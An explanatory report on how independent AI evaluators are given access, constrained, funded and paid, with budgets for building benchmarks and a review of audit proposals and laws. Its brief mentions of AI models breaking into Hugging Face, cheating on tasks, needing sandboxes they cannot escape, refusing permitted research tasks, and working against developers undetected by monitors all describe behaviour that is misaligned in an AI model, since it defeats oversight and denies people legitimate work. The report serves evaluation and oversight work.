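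OpenAI also influences who does the work and whom they talk to. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and the company can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that employees help outsiders "find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

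Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals might lead cautious employees to tell evaluators less.

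#### The right to review a report

Companies have good reasons to review a report before publication, since it might reveal a trade secret, a customer's data or a way around a safeguard. But the right to review a report can also let a company suppress an embarrassing conclusion, and the terms of review vary greatly.

| Assessment | Limits on publication | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the report, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | METR |
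| SecureBio's reviews for Anthropic | SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish results | UA.News |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | Anthropic cannot block publication but may request removals in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | UA.News |
| Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
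| Transluce's work inside OpenAI | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce |

METR has much stronger rights at Anthropic than it had in the Sol evaluation. It can also tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR considers the removal justified. SecureBio is on the lowest of three levels in Anthropic's system. Evaluators on the middle level get more information and may publish without approval. So far METR is the only evaluator on the highest level.

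OpenAI's older contracts were stricter than these categories suggest. In excerpts it published in 2025, an evaluator's own results from an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish them. In one agreement, most of the confidentiality duty ends after two years, when the model would be obsolete and the results of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust it.

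In practice, OpenAI may not use all its powers. METR said it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the Sol report only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning is fair, because an informal understanding would be most likely to fail when a report threatened an important release.

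The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the worst restriction in Transluce's agreement. A company's most capable model is often unreleased. If Transluce found nothing alarming in the public models but serious problems in an internal one, its public report could describe only the public models. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so somebody outside OpenAI's management can act on them, but the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

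#### Jobs and friendships

El Destape reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know where to look for problems and can tell when an explanation doesn't make sense. They may also find it harder to suspect a friend, or may hope to work for their old employer again.

An AI company can also buy an evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the assessment's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

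OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for "cool off periods". If the cool off periods stop an assessor from taking a job at the company for a year or two, they would address the most direct temptation, but they cannot do much about existing friendships.

### The criticism of METR in September 2026

In his essay, Amodei named METR as an example of the kind of evaluator AI companies should let in. Within days, critics questioned whether METR could be independent of Anthropic.

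The writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Accountants generally cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied.

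Others focused on money. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund METR through Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that his organization had not received the shares. Moskovitz said his foundation held all of the shares and he did not benefit from them personally.

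METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It doesn't list Coefficient Giving as a donor either, so an important link in Bass's chain is missing. A weaker version of the concern is more plausible. Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. A foundation with that much wealth in one AI company will have more to give away if the company does well, so evaluators that rely on it are not financially separate from the industry, even if nobody at the foundation tries to influence a report.

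METR's policy on money also doesn't address Gyges's objection about personal ties. METR could keep staff with close friends at Anthropic off assessments of Anthropic, and publish how often it does so. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so it might not have enough experienced people left to do the assessments. Larger evaluators could enforce strict rules more easily, which is one reason to want evaluation organisations to grow.

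Gyges's point about authority applies to any evaluator that a company admits voluntarily, including Accenture. Only a law or a binding contract can prevent the company from ending the arrangement. Until one exists, publicity is probably the best protection. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, but it would have to explain the decision to a public that knows what it promised.

### The case for taking company money

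AI companies create the risks that evaluators study and earn the profits, so it seems fair that they pay for evaluations. When METR staff helped investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, donors in effect paid for work that OpenAI, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, could easily have afforded. If companies paid for routine assessments, foundations could use their money for questions no company wants to ask.

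Company money is also available now. Anthropic announced a partner six days after promising to embed evaluators. A government programme would first need legislation or a budget, and a pooled fund would need rival companies to agree on contributions and rules.

More money would also allow better work. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site, over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. A larger team would have helped, as would longer access.

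The strongest objection is that an evaluator may need the company's next contract, even if its current fee is fixed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom worries that evaluators who depend on a few large AI companies will "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. The risk is greater when a company can choose among several evaluators, because it can hire the most lenient one.

Selling other products creates a similar problem. Apollo Research hopes to sell its monitoring software first to the leading companies building or using AI agents. OpenAI is an obvious potential customer, and Apollo Research is now assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that works against its developers. A harsh report could offend OpenAI or persuade it that it needs better monitoring, so Apollo Research might have reasons to minimise problems or to exaggerate them.

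It seems reasonable for an evaluator to take company money for work that the company needs anyway, such as checking its methods before a release. The case for taking it is much weaker when the public or a regulator will rely on the result to decide whether a model is safe, because a fee from the company makes a favourable verdict harder to trust, even if the evaluator did everything right.

### Do the safeguards work?

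Disclosure takes little effort and would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath. To be useful, it has to cover fees, free computing, limits on access and rights of review. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can see which questions it could not investigate. It will also describe its working conditions according to the AEF-1 standard. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and readers have no good way to judge how much a particular payment or friendship has changed a report.

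**Editorial control** addresses the problem more directly if the contract guarantees it. The most useful clause lets the evaluator describe a removal and say whether it was justified. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal, which at least discourages OpenAI from withholding confirmation without a good reason. Editorial control does not help, however, if the company never showed the evaluator the relevant evidence.

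**A cap on any one payer's share** of an evaluator's income lets the evaluator report honestly without risking bankruptcy, but only if the cap is low. Under a 50% limit, like the one METR used to apply to gifts from AI company employees, an evaluator could still lose half its income after one unpopular report. Under a 10% limit, it could survive the loss of a payer by delaying a few hires. Five AI companies could still provide half of its income, so it would also need a limit on the industry's total share. Both limits should count free tokens at a realistic price.

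**Data that the payer cannot see** is the best protection for a benchmark. A gap between a model's scores on the visible and hidden problems is a warning sign only if the hidden set is large enough. Suppose a model's true success rate is about 50% on both sets. With 250 visible problems and 50 hidden ones, as OpenAI's original FrontierMath order was meant to have, chance alone will produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points in 95% of cases. With Tier 4's 30 visible and 20 hidden problems, that range grows to about 28 points. A company could therefore gain a substantial unfair advantage on Tier 4 before the hidden problems clearly revealed it.

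An evaluator can improve this check by hiding more problems or by writing new ones after the company has fixed its model. Both options cost money, and a company that pays for a benchmark may not want to pay for problems it can't use. A foundation could pay for these problems instead, and the company would then have no claim to see them. The grant would be fairly small, since the company would already have paid for the methods and most of the tasks.

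## What does a project cost, and how does a researcher choose a route and apply?

A benchmark of 60 difficult tasks for AI agents costs roughly £900,000. About two-thirds of that pays the people who build and check the tasks and lead the project. One researcher can make a ten-task pilot for about $85,000. In late 2026, the pilot is easier to fund than the full benchmark because the funding calls that paid for large single benchmarks have closed.

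### What each part costs

#### Building tasks

Each task needs a realistic setting, instructions, a working solution and a way to grade attempts. *AgentSynth* (2025) compared the labour behind several older benchmarks and found that one took 4.4 hours per task and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, took about 17. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate in *TasteVal* (2026) that they spent 30 hours on each of eight tasks that measure how well a model plans AI experiments. A task that takes a world-class expert days to solve could easily take 40 hours to build.

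The hourly rate matters just as much. *AgentSynth* assumes $2 to $25 an hour, which is too low for an experienced security researcher. AISI's bounty rate of £100–200 an hour is more realistic for evaluating dangerous capabilities.

Checking takes longer than most people plan for. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that grade other agents' work, annotators spent four hours on each task, and the other stages added more than three hours. Extra review passes pushed the project past its original estimate. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repaired faults in the tasks and grading software of a benchmark the same team had released three months earlier.

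Some tasks also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company Equistamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The flaws for ten such tasks could cost $1 million, not including the cost of writing the code.

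#### Human attempts

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. METR's study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR researcher said the human attempts cost over $150,000, not counting the task bounty or the supporting software. That is about $59 an hour if the money and the hours cover the same attempts.

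Harder tasks require more highly paid people. The expert attempts in *TasteVal* cost an average of $9,123 each, including pay at $119 an hour, computing and the AI model that carried out the experiments. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the attempts cost about $219,000 in total. A run by the best model cost $282, or 3% of the average cost of an expert attempt. Redwood Research arrived at the same percentage for models working at the limit of their abilities on METR's tasks.

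A budget should also allow for failed attempts. On METR's longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If two experts each have an even chance of completing a task, both will fail about a quarter of the time, and the evaluator will have to estimate how long the task takes. Such estimates are common. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged collection.

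Testing a sample of tasks can be enough. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, experts who had not written the tasks attempted 20% of them. They found minor faults in 10% of tasks, and the builders then looked for the same faults in the rest. The tasks took them 1.37 hours on average, compared with the experts' estimate of 1.70 hours.

The people who time the attempts shouldn't earn more when the attempts take longer. The contributor who wrote *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* had to recruit a tester for the task, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they were honest but remained uneasy about the incentive. Paying a fixed fee, or having someone else recruit the testers, would avoid the problem.

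#### Model runs

Running models now costs so much more that figures from 2025 are a poor guide to current costs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used data from the same leaderboard and found that testing one agent on eight benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800.

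Li and colleagues let agents work for up to three hours on each of 77 tasks. One pass through the benchmark cost $285 with the cheapest model, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, and $30,581 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra made up more than half the cost of testing all 15 models. It cost $397 per task, almost six times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier. An applicant who based a summer budget on Sol's price could have run out of money testing Astra by autumn.

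These estimates use list prices and leave out the discount companies give when a model processes the same text again. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to take more advantage of this discount, which cut the cost of running the model they were testing about fivefold without affecting its performance.

Stopping early saves even more. In Li and colleagues' tests, the first hour took 18% of the spending and produced 58% of the solutions, while the third hour took 51% and produced 21%. But a one-hour limit would have moved Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. A short limit is suitable only as a first check when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that succeeds slowly may still be dangerous.

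Repeating runs multiplies the cost of an evaluation. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times at about $320,000. It also cites a case in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. An evaluator testing whether a model can ever do something dangerous also needs repeated runs, because a single failure could be bad luck.

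#### Staff, security and overheads

Someone has to hire the task writers, check their work, run the models and read the results. Models also cheat, so a person must inspect suspicious successes. *TasteVal* used an AI auditor to examine every run, and its creators confirmed each violation.

Security costs depend on what the benchmark tests. A mathematics benchmark may need little more than private storage, while a hacking benchmark needs an isolated network that the agent can't escape. The host organisation's fee is in addition to all other costs.

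### A budget for 60 tasks

Suppose a team wants to build 60 difficult tasks, spending 40 hours on each. At the AI Security Institute's bounty rate, building them would alone cost £240,000–480,000, more than the £200,000 limit on a Challenge Fund grant. The table uses the middle of that range and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The lead's pay, review time and security costs are assumptions.

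| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | 2,400 hours at £150 | £360,000 |
| Independent review | 300 hours at £150 | £45,000 |
| Human attempts | Two attempts at each of 20 tasks, 16 hours each, at £90 an hour | £58,000 |
| First model runs | Three runs per task with each of four models, including Astra and Sol | £71,000 |
| Retesting | Eight later models at Sol's price, on half the tasks | £37,000 |
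| Project lead | 18 months at £120,000 a year, including employment costs | £180,000 |
| Security and test environment | Allowance | £25,000 |
| Contingency | 10% | £78,000 |
| Host organisation | 7% of spending | £60,000 |
| **Total** | | **£914,000** |

The total would be about £755,000 at the bottom of AISI's pay range and about £1.07 million at the top. Human attempts at all 60 tasks would add about £115,000 before contingency and fees. Halving the number of tasks to 30 would reduce the total by much less than half, to about £577,000, because the lead and the security would cost the same.

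The total is about $1.2 million, within the $200,000 to $5 million range that Coefficient Giving offered in its 2025 call. The budget would also have fitted the 2023 benchmark call.

### What one researcher can do

A researcher working alone for six months could build ten tasks at 30 hours each. That takes about eight weeks and leaves time to run the models and write up the results.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
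|---|---|---|
| Researcher's pay | Six months at $90,000 a year | $45,000 |
| Human attempts | One eight-hour attempt per task at $119 an hour | $9,500 |
| Outside reviewer | 40 hours at $119 | $4,800 |
| Model runs | Three runs per task with Sol and two cheaper models, one with Astra | $7,500 |
| Retesting | Allowance | $3,000 |
| Contingency | 10% | $7,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor | 10% of the grant | $8,500 |
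| **Total** | | **$85,300** |

This is small enough for the Transformative AI Fund, although it would take about 8% of the money the fund started with.

A researcher can also improve an existing benchmark. For example, they could time people on the 26 long tasks for which METR relied on estimates of human time, if METR agreed to share the tasks. Two eight-hour attempts at each task would cost about $50,000 at $119 an hour, and more if any task takes longer.

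Studies of why agents fail can also be fairly cheap. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies how agents recover from mistakes, lists $16,493 in fees for using companies' models. It also used 9,322 hours of computing on specialised chips for models that the researchers ran themselves. At $2.50 an hour, the price *TasteVal* uses for a different chip, those hours would add about $23,000. A researcher who plans to save money by using freely available models should check who will pay for the computing time.

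### Start with the decision

Before designing tasks, the researcher should write down who will use the result and what they might do differently because of it. The result might trigger a company's if-then commitment, or help a government decide whether to restrict a model. If nobody would act differently after a high score, a funder concerned with catastrophic risk has little reason to pay.

The decision also determines how many tasks the benchmark needs. Suppose a company will act if a model succeeds at half of all attacks of a certain kind. If the model's true success rate is exactly 50%, its score on 60 randomly chosen tasks will fall between about 37% and 63% in 95% of cases. On ten tasks, it could easily score anywhere from 20% to 80%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tasks. A ten-task pilot can show that the method works, or that current models are nowhere near the threshold,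 but it cannot show whether a model close to the threshold is above or below it.

### Choosing a route

| Project | Route to try first | What the applicant needs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot below about $150,000 | Transformative AI Fund or a Manifund regrantor | A concrete plan, ideally with early results | Sometimes days at Manifund; no promised response time at the fund |
| Further work by a small organisation | Survival and Flourishing Fund | An organisation or fiscal sponsor | Six to eight months, with some early payments |
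| New evaluation organisation or team, $200,000 or more | Project Tailwind | Plans that go well beyond one benchmark | Probably months |
| Test that a government has specified | Contract | A registered organisation with staff ready to start | Often only a few weeks to prepare a bid |
| Test that many businesses would buy | Customers or investors | A company and evidence of repeat demand | Depends on negotiation |

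Nothing in this table is an obvious fit for the 60-task benchmark. It is too large for the small funds and too narrow for Project Tailwind. The average grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025 was about $390,000. The best plan is probably to pay for a pilot with a small grant, then propose the full benchmark as part of an established evaluator's programme.

Lists of funders go out of date quickly. *Funding*, a directory for AI safety projects, listed the Long-Term Future Fund as accepting applications at any time, but that fund is now closing. It also listed a Schmidt Sciences programme with grants of up to $5 million, which stopped taking applications on 17 May 2026. Applicants should check the funder's own site before writing anything.

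### Finding a host

Many foundations and donor-advised funds pay only registered charities. Setting up a charity takes time and money, so a small project usually joins an existing organisation. A university can receive the grant for its own staff. Other researchers need a fiscal sponsor, which pays salaries and bills, keeps the accounts and makes sure the project spends the money on its charitable purpose.

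Convergence Analysis offers this service for about 7% of spending, but only to projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The pilot would be too small, since it costs $85,300 in total. Ashgro's *FAQs* give a typical fee of 5–10% of a project's income. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* lists fees that fall as the grant grows, from 9% on grants below $50,000 to 2% on any money above $1 million.

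| Grant | Convergence Analysis | Ashgro | Rethink Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85,300 | Too small | $4,300–8,500 | $6,000 |
| $200,000 | About $13,000 | $10,000–20,000 | $14,000 |
| $1.2 million | About $79,000 | $60,000–120,000 | $46,000 |

*Founder Toolkit* names several more sponsors, including Rethink Priorities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

A researcher should compare sponsors' terms as well as their fees. At Ashgro, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor, and the project leader becomes an employee. The researcher should ask who will own the tasks and whether the project can keep them if it leaves. The sponsor's rules will also apply to the project's hiring and political work.

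Sponsors want projects that are likely to get funding, but SFF won't recommend money to an independent researcher who has no sponsor. The researcher can ask a sponsor to agree to take on the project if the grant is awarded. Convergence Analysis promises an answer within two weeks of a first call, so this need not delay an application much.

### Getting access to models

Anyone can test a public model through its ordinary interface, which is enough for most pilots. A researcher whose project depends on unreleased models should have the company's agreement before applying.

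The agreement should cover how much the researcher can use the model, as well as permission to use it. Axios reported that testers often share one access point and quickly reach its usage limit. The 60-task budget includes 180 runs for each of the four models. If each run takes up to three hours and the company allows four at a time, testing one model could take more than five and a half days, compared with the four business days SecureBio had with Astra.

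Models may also refuse tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks, although the benchmark covers AI research, not weapons or hacking. Refusals are likely to be more common in a benchmark about biological weapons, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. An applicant who needs a version that refuses less should ask the developer for it early and attach the reply to the proposal. If the developer won't agree, the project can use open-weight models, but the results may be weak evidence about the most capable systems.

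### Writing the first application

In an expression of interest, the applicant should explain what decision the test will inform, why existing benchmarks can't inform it, what a pilot has shown and what the money will buy. Naming the closest earlier work matters because a reviewer who knows of a similar benchmark will otherwise wonder whether the applicant knows of it too.

In *Any tips on applying for EA funding?*, Eevee (2024) asked how to fund an independent AI safety project. (EA, or effective altruism, is a philanthropic movement with many donors in AI safety.) A commenter, calebp, said he appreciates applications that include a concrete plan, even a basic one, and describe anything the applicant has already tried. He also advised applying to several funders and explaining why a grant would be better than a job or training programme.

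Applicants don't have to get the budget exactly right. According to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, a grantmaker can ask for more of one part and less of another, change the length of the grant or make the second half conditional, so it helps to show what the project could achieve with less money. For the 60-task benchmark, the applicant might offer to build ten tasks first, and the other 50 only if the first ten distinguish between models.

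### Planning for months without income

The researcher in the smaller budget earns $7,500 a month. If they went without that income during a seven-month wait for a decision, which is possible at Coefficient Giving, they would forgo $52,500, more than the pay for the whole project. Most people should keep their jobs until the money arrives and propose a start date that depends on when it does. An organisation paid in arrears also needs savings to cover the first months of work.

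Applying to several funders at once reduces the risk of getting no funding. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where many funders can see the same project and outsiders can comment on it. The round could pay for only about 11 pilots at $85,300 each, so an applicant should not rely on it alone. Applicants should also tell each funder about their other applications, because the funders may want to share the cost.

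Model prices can change during the wait, so the applicant should get new quotes just before signing the grant agreement and ask whether money saved on one item can pay for another.

### Agreeing what to publish

The researcher, the funder, the host and any company that provides access should agree in writing on who can publish the results and who can see the private tasks. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld all eight tasks so that models could not train on them, but published full instructions for a similar task they had decided not to use. This is a useful compromise because readers can judge the style and difficulty of the tasks without seeing the test itself.

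Contracts with task writers need the same care. A contract can forbid writers from reusing private task ideas elsewhere, but the evaluator would have trouble detecting a breach. The contributor to METR's tasks pointed out that METR could hardly have known if a writer had done this.

A team testing for dangerous capabilities should also decide, before the first run, which details of a worrying result it would withhold, whom it would tell at the company and in government, and how long it would wait before publishing. Tasks built on unpublished software flaws are especially difficult because the team should report each flaw to the software's maker. Once the maker fixes and announces the flaw, future models can learn about it and the task loses much of its value, so the budget has to include replacement tasks.

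### Why applications fail

Reviewers will doubt a benchmark that may be saturated before it is finished. In January 2026 METR reported that it had expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new collection as nearly saturated. A two-year schedule with a fixed set of tasks is therefore a warning sign in an application, especially if current models already solve some of the hardest tasks. Open-ended scoring helps a benchmark stay useful for longer. Opus 5.5 matched the best human results on *TasteVal* with less than half the computing time, but the benchmark can still measure better models because the highest possible scores are far above what the experts achieved.

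Some applicants present a general skill as a specific danger. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes the number puzzle 2048 and advice on buying a company. The benchmark is a good test of whether an agent can keep working for hours, but a government couldn't tell from a high score whether the agent could attack a power grid. Coefficient Giving preferred tests of hacking to tests of programming, and most preferred tests of the steps where attackers usually fail. If an applicant can't say which step towards the harm would become easier as scores rise, the test is probably too general.

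A missing human comparison is easy to spot in the budget, which includes no money for experts or far too little. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark of web research and office documents, did not report a controlled comparison. It estimated that one human attempt at each of its 110 tasks, at three hours per task and $15 an hour, would cost $4,950. At the $119 an hour that *TasteVal* used, the cost would be about $39,000. An applicant who can't afford this can test a fifth of the tasks, as *APEX-Agents* did.

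Budgets also often leave out money for retesting. The schedule ends when the paper comes out, and the next important model appears a few weeks later. Retesting can use a subset of the tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a method that uses only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. It cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while ranking models in nearly the same order. However, it leaves out the hardest tasks, which are the ones that would reveal a new danger, so a safety evaluator should add them back.

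Funders hesitate if an applicant's earlier grant produced nothing and the applicant never explained why, or if another funder has raised concerns about the applicant's competence. It is better to describe a failed project briefly and honestly than to leave it out.

Good applications also fail because funders receive too many of them. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes an unsuccessful application to the Mozilla Foundation, where more than 1,000 people competed for ten places. If each spent ten hours applying, they spent about 1,000 hours for every place awarded. Mozilla's rejection gave the acceptance rate and described what the strongest applications had in common, which the applicant used to improve a proposal to SFF. Such feedback is rare, so a newcomer should ask an experienced evaluator to read the draft before submitting it.

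## Who should pay when independent evaluation becomes routine?

AI companies should probably pay for routine evaluations of their models, but through a common pool, with somebody else choosing the evaluator and paying it from that pool. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India supports this arrangement, especially when some of the auditors' work is also rechecked. The American laws and bills of 2026 mostly let a company choose and pay its own auditor, and rely on licensing, disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules to keep the auditor honest. Fees for routine audits will fund little research on new tests unless somebody sets money aside for it.

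### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor to assess whether the controls are effective, and have a board committee at each company review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026).

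The White House published deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but that no date was set for finishing the audits. CNBC noted in October that the accord also did not specify how to fund outside evaluators. With four weeks to find an auditor, each company will almost certainly hire and pay one itself.

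An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and very large models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but the developer still chooses the auditor.

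The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, as Kahn reported. This lowers evaluators' costs, but they still need money to pay their staff.

### The main proposals

#### A pooled fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies at the time. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would need red-teaming experience and good security, and would have to stop working with a company after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference.

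If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year, about twice what METR's donors promised it over six months in 2026. But Anthropic has committed an average of $200 million a year to embedded evaluation. A company would have to invest $400 billion a year to contribute that much at a 0.05% rate, so the rate may be too low to fund the kind of access companies now promise.

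The plan's main weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. A company that disliked an assessment could stop paying, and its competitors might then wonder why they should continue. The plan is also vague about who would check the assessors' work before formal accreditation exists.

#### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system. Because the body would assign the auditors, companies could not choose a lenient one, and auditors could not win more work by pleasing the companies they audit.

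Because the fees are optional, a company that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out. Congress could solve this by making the fees compulsory, or by allowing only participating companies to sell AI to the government.

#### Licensed verification organisations

The nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Under the plan in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would set the outcomes AI systems must achieve, and competing IVOs would check whether the systems achieve them. Companies would take part voluntarily, in return for a trusted signal of safety and more legal certainty.

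The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the biggest developers. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of obligation, based on a developer's finances over the previous three years:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.
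- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks and precautions are good enough.

In both cases the company chooses the evaluator. The bill bans compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, and leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding largely to Commerce Department regulations.

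The bill would give IVOs much stronger rights than most evaluators have today. At least every six months, an IVO would have to send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not keep bad news from the government. The company could remove sensitive details from the public version. The department could order another assessment to check a finding. It would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately protected and the IVO had not warned of the problem.

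Fathom, which helped draft the bill, argues that competition and the threat of losing a licence would push IVOs to improve their methods. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years before anything exposed its mistakes. In the meantime, companies might prefer it to stricter competitors.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said the wider package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, so the Illinois audits might never begin in their current form.

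California has passed two laws on AI auditors, both signed on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), an independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

The other law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only measures what models can do may not have to register.

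#### Direct public funding

A government can also pay for evaluations itself, using its own staff or hiring outsiders, as AISI and the European AI Office do. The company then has no say in who tests its model. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that a June 2026 draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times the maximum Congress set for the centre in 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

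A government could charge developers for evaluations so that taxpayers don't have to pay. The FRONTIER Act already includes a smaller fee of this kind, which covers the cost of registering large developers.

| Proposal or law | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | AI companies, voluntarily | A nonprofit | The nonprofit at first, later accreditation bodies |
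| Federal clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |
| FRONTIER Act | The company assessed | The company; very large developers must use a licensed IVO | The Commerce Department, for IVOs |
| California laws | The company assessed, if it wants an audit | The company | A state agency |
| Illinois law | The company assessed | The company | No licensing body |
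| Direct public funding | Taxpayers | A government agency | The agency and the legislature |

### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but the plants chose and paid them. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar system.

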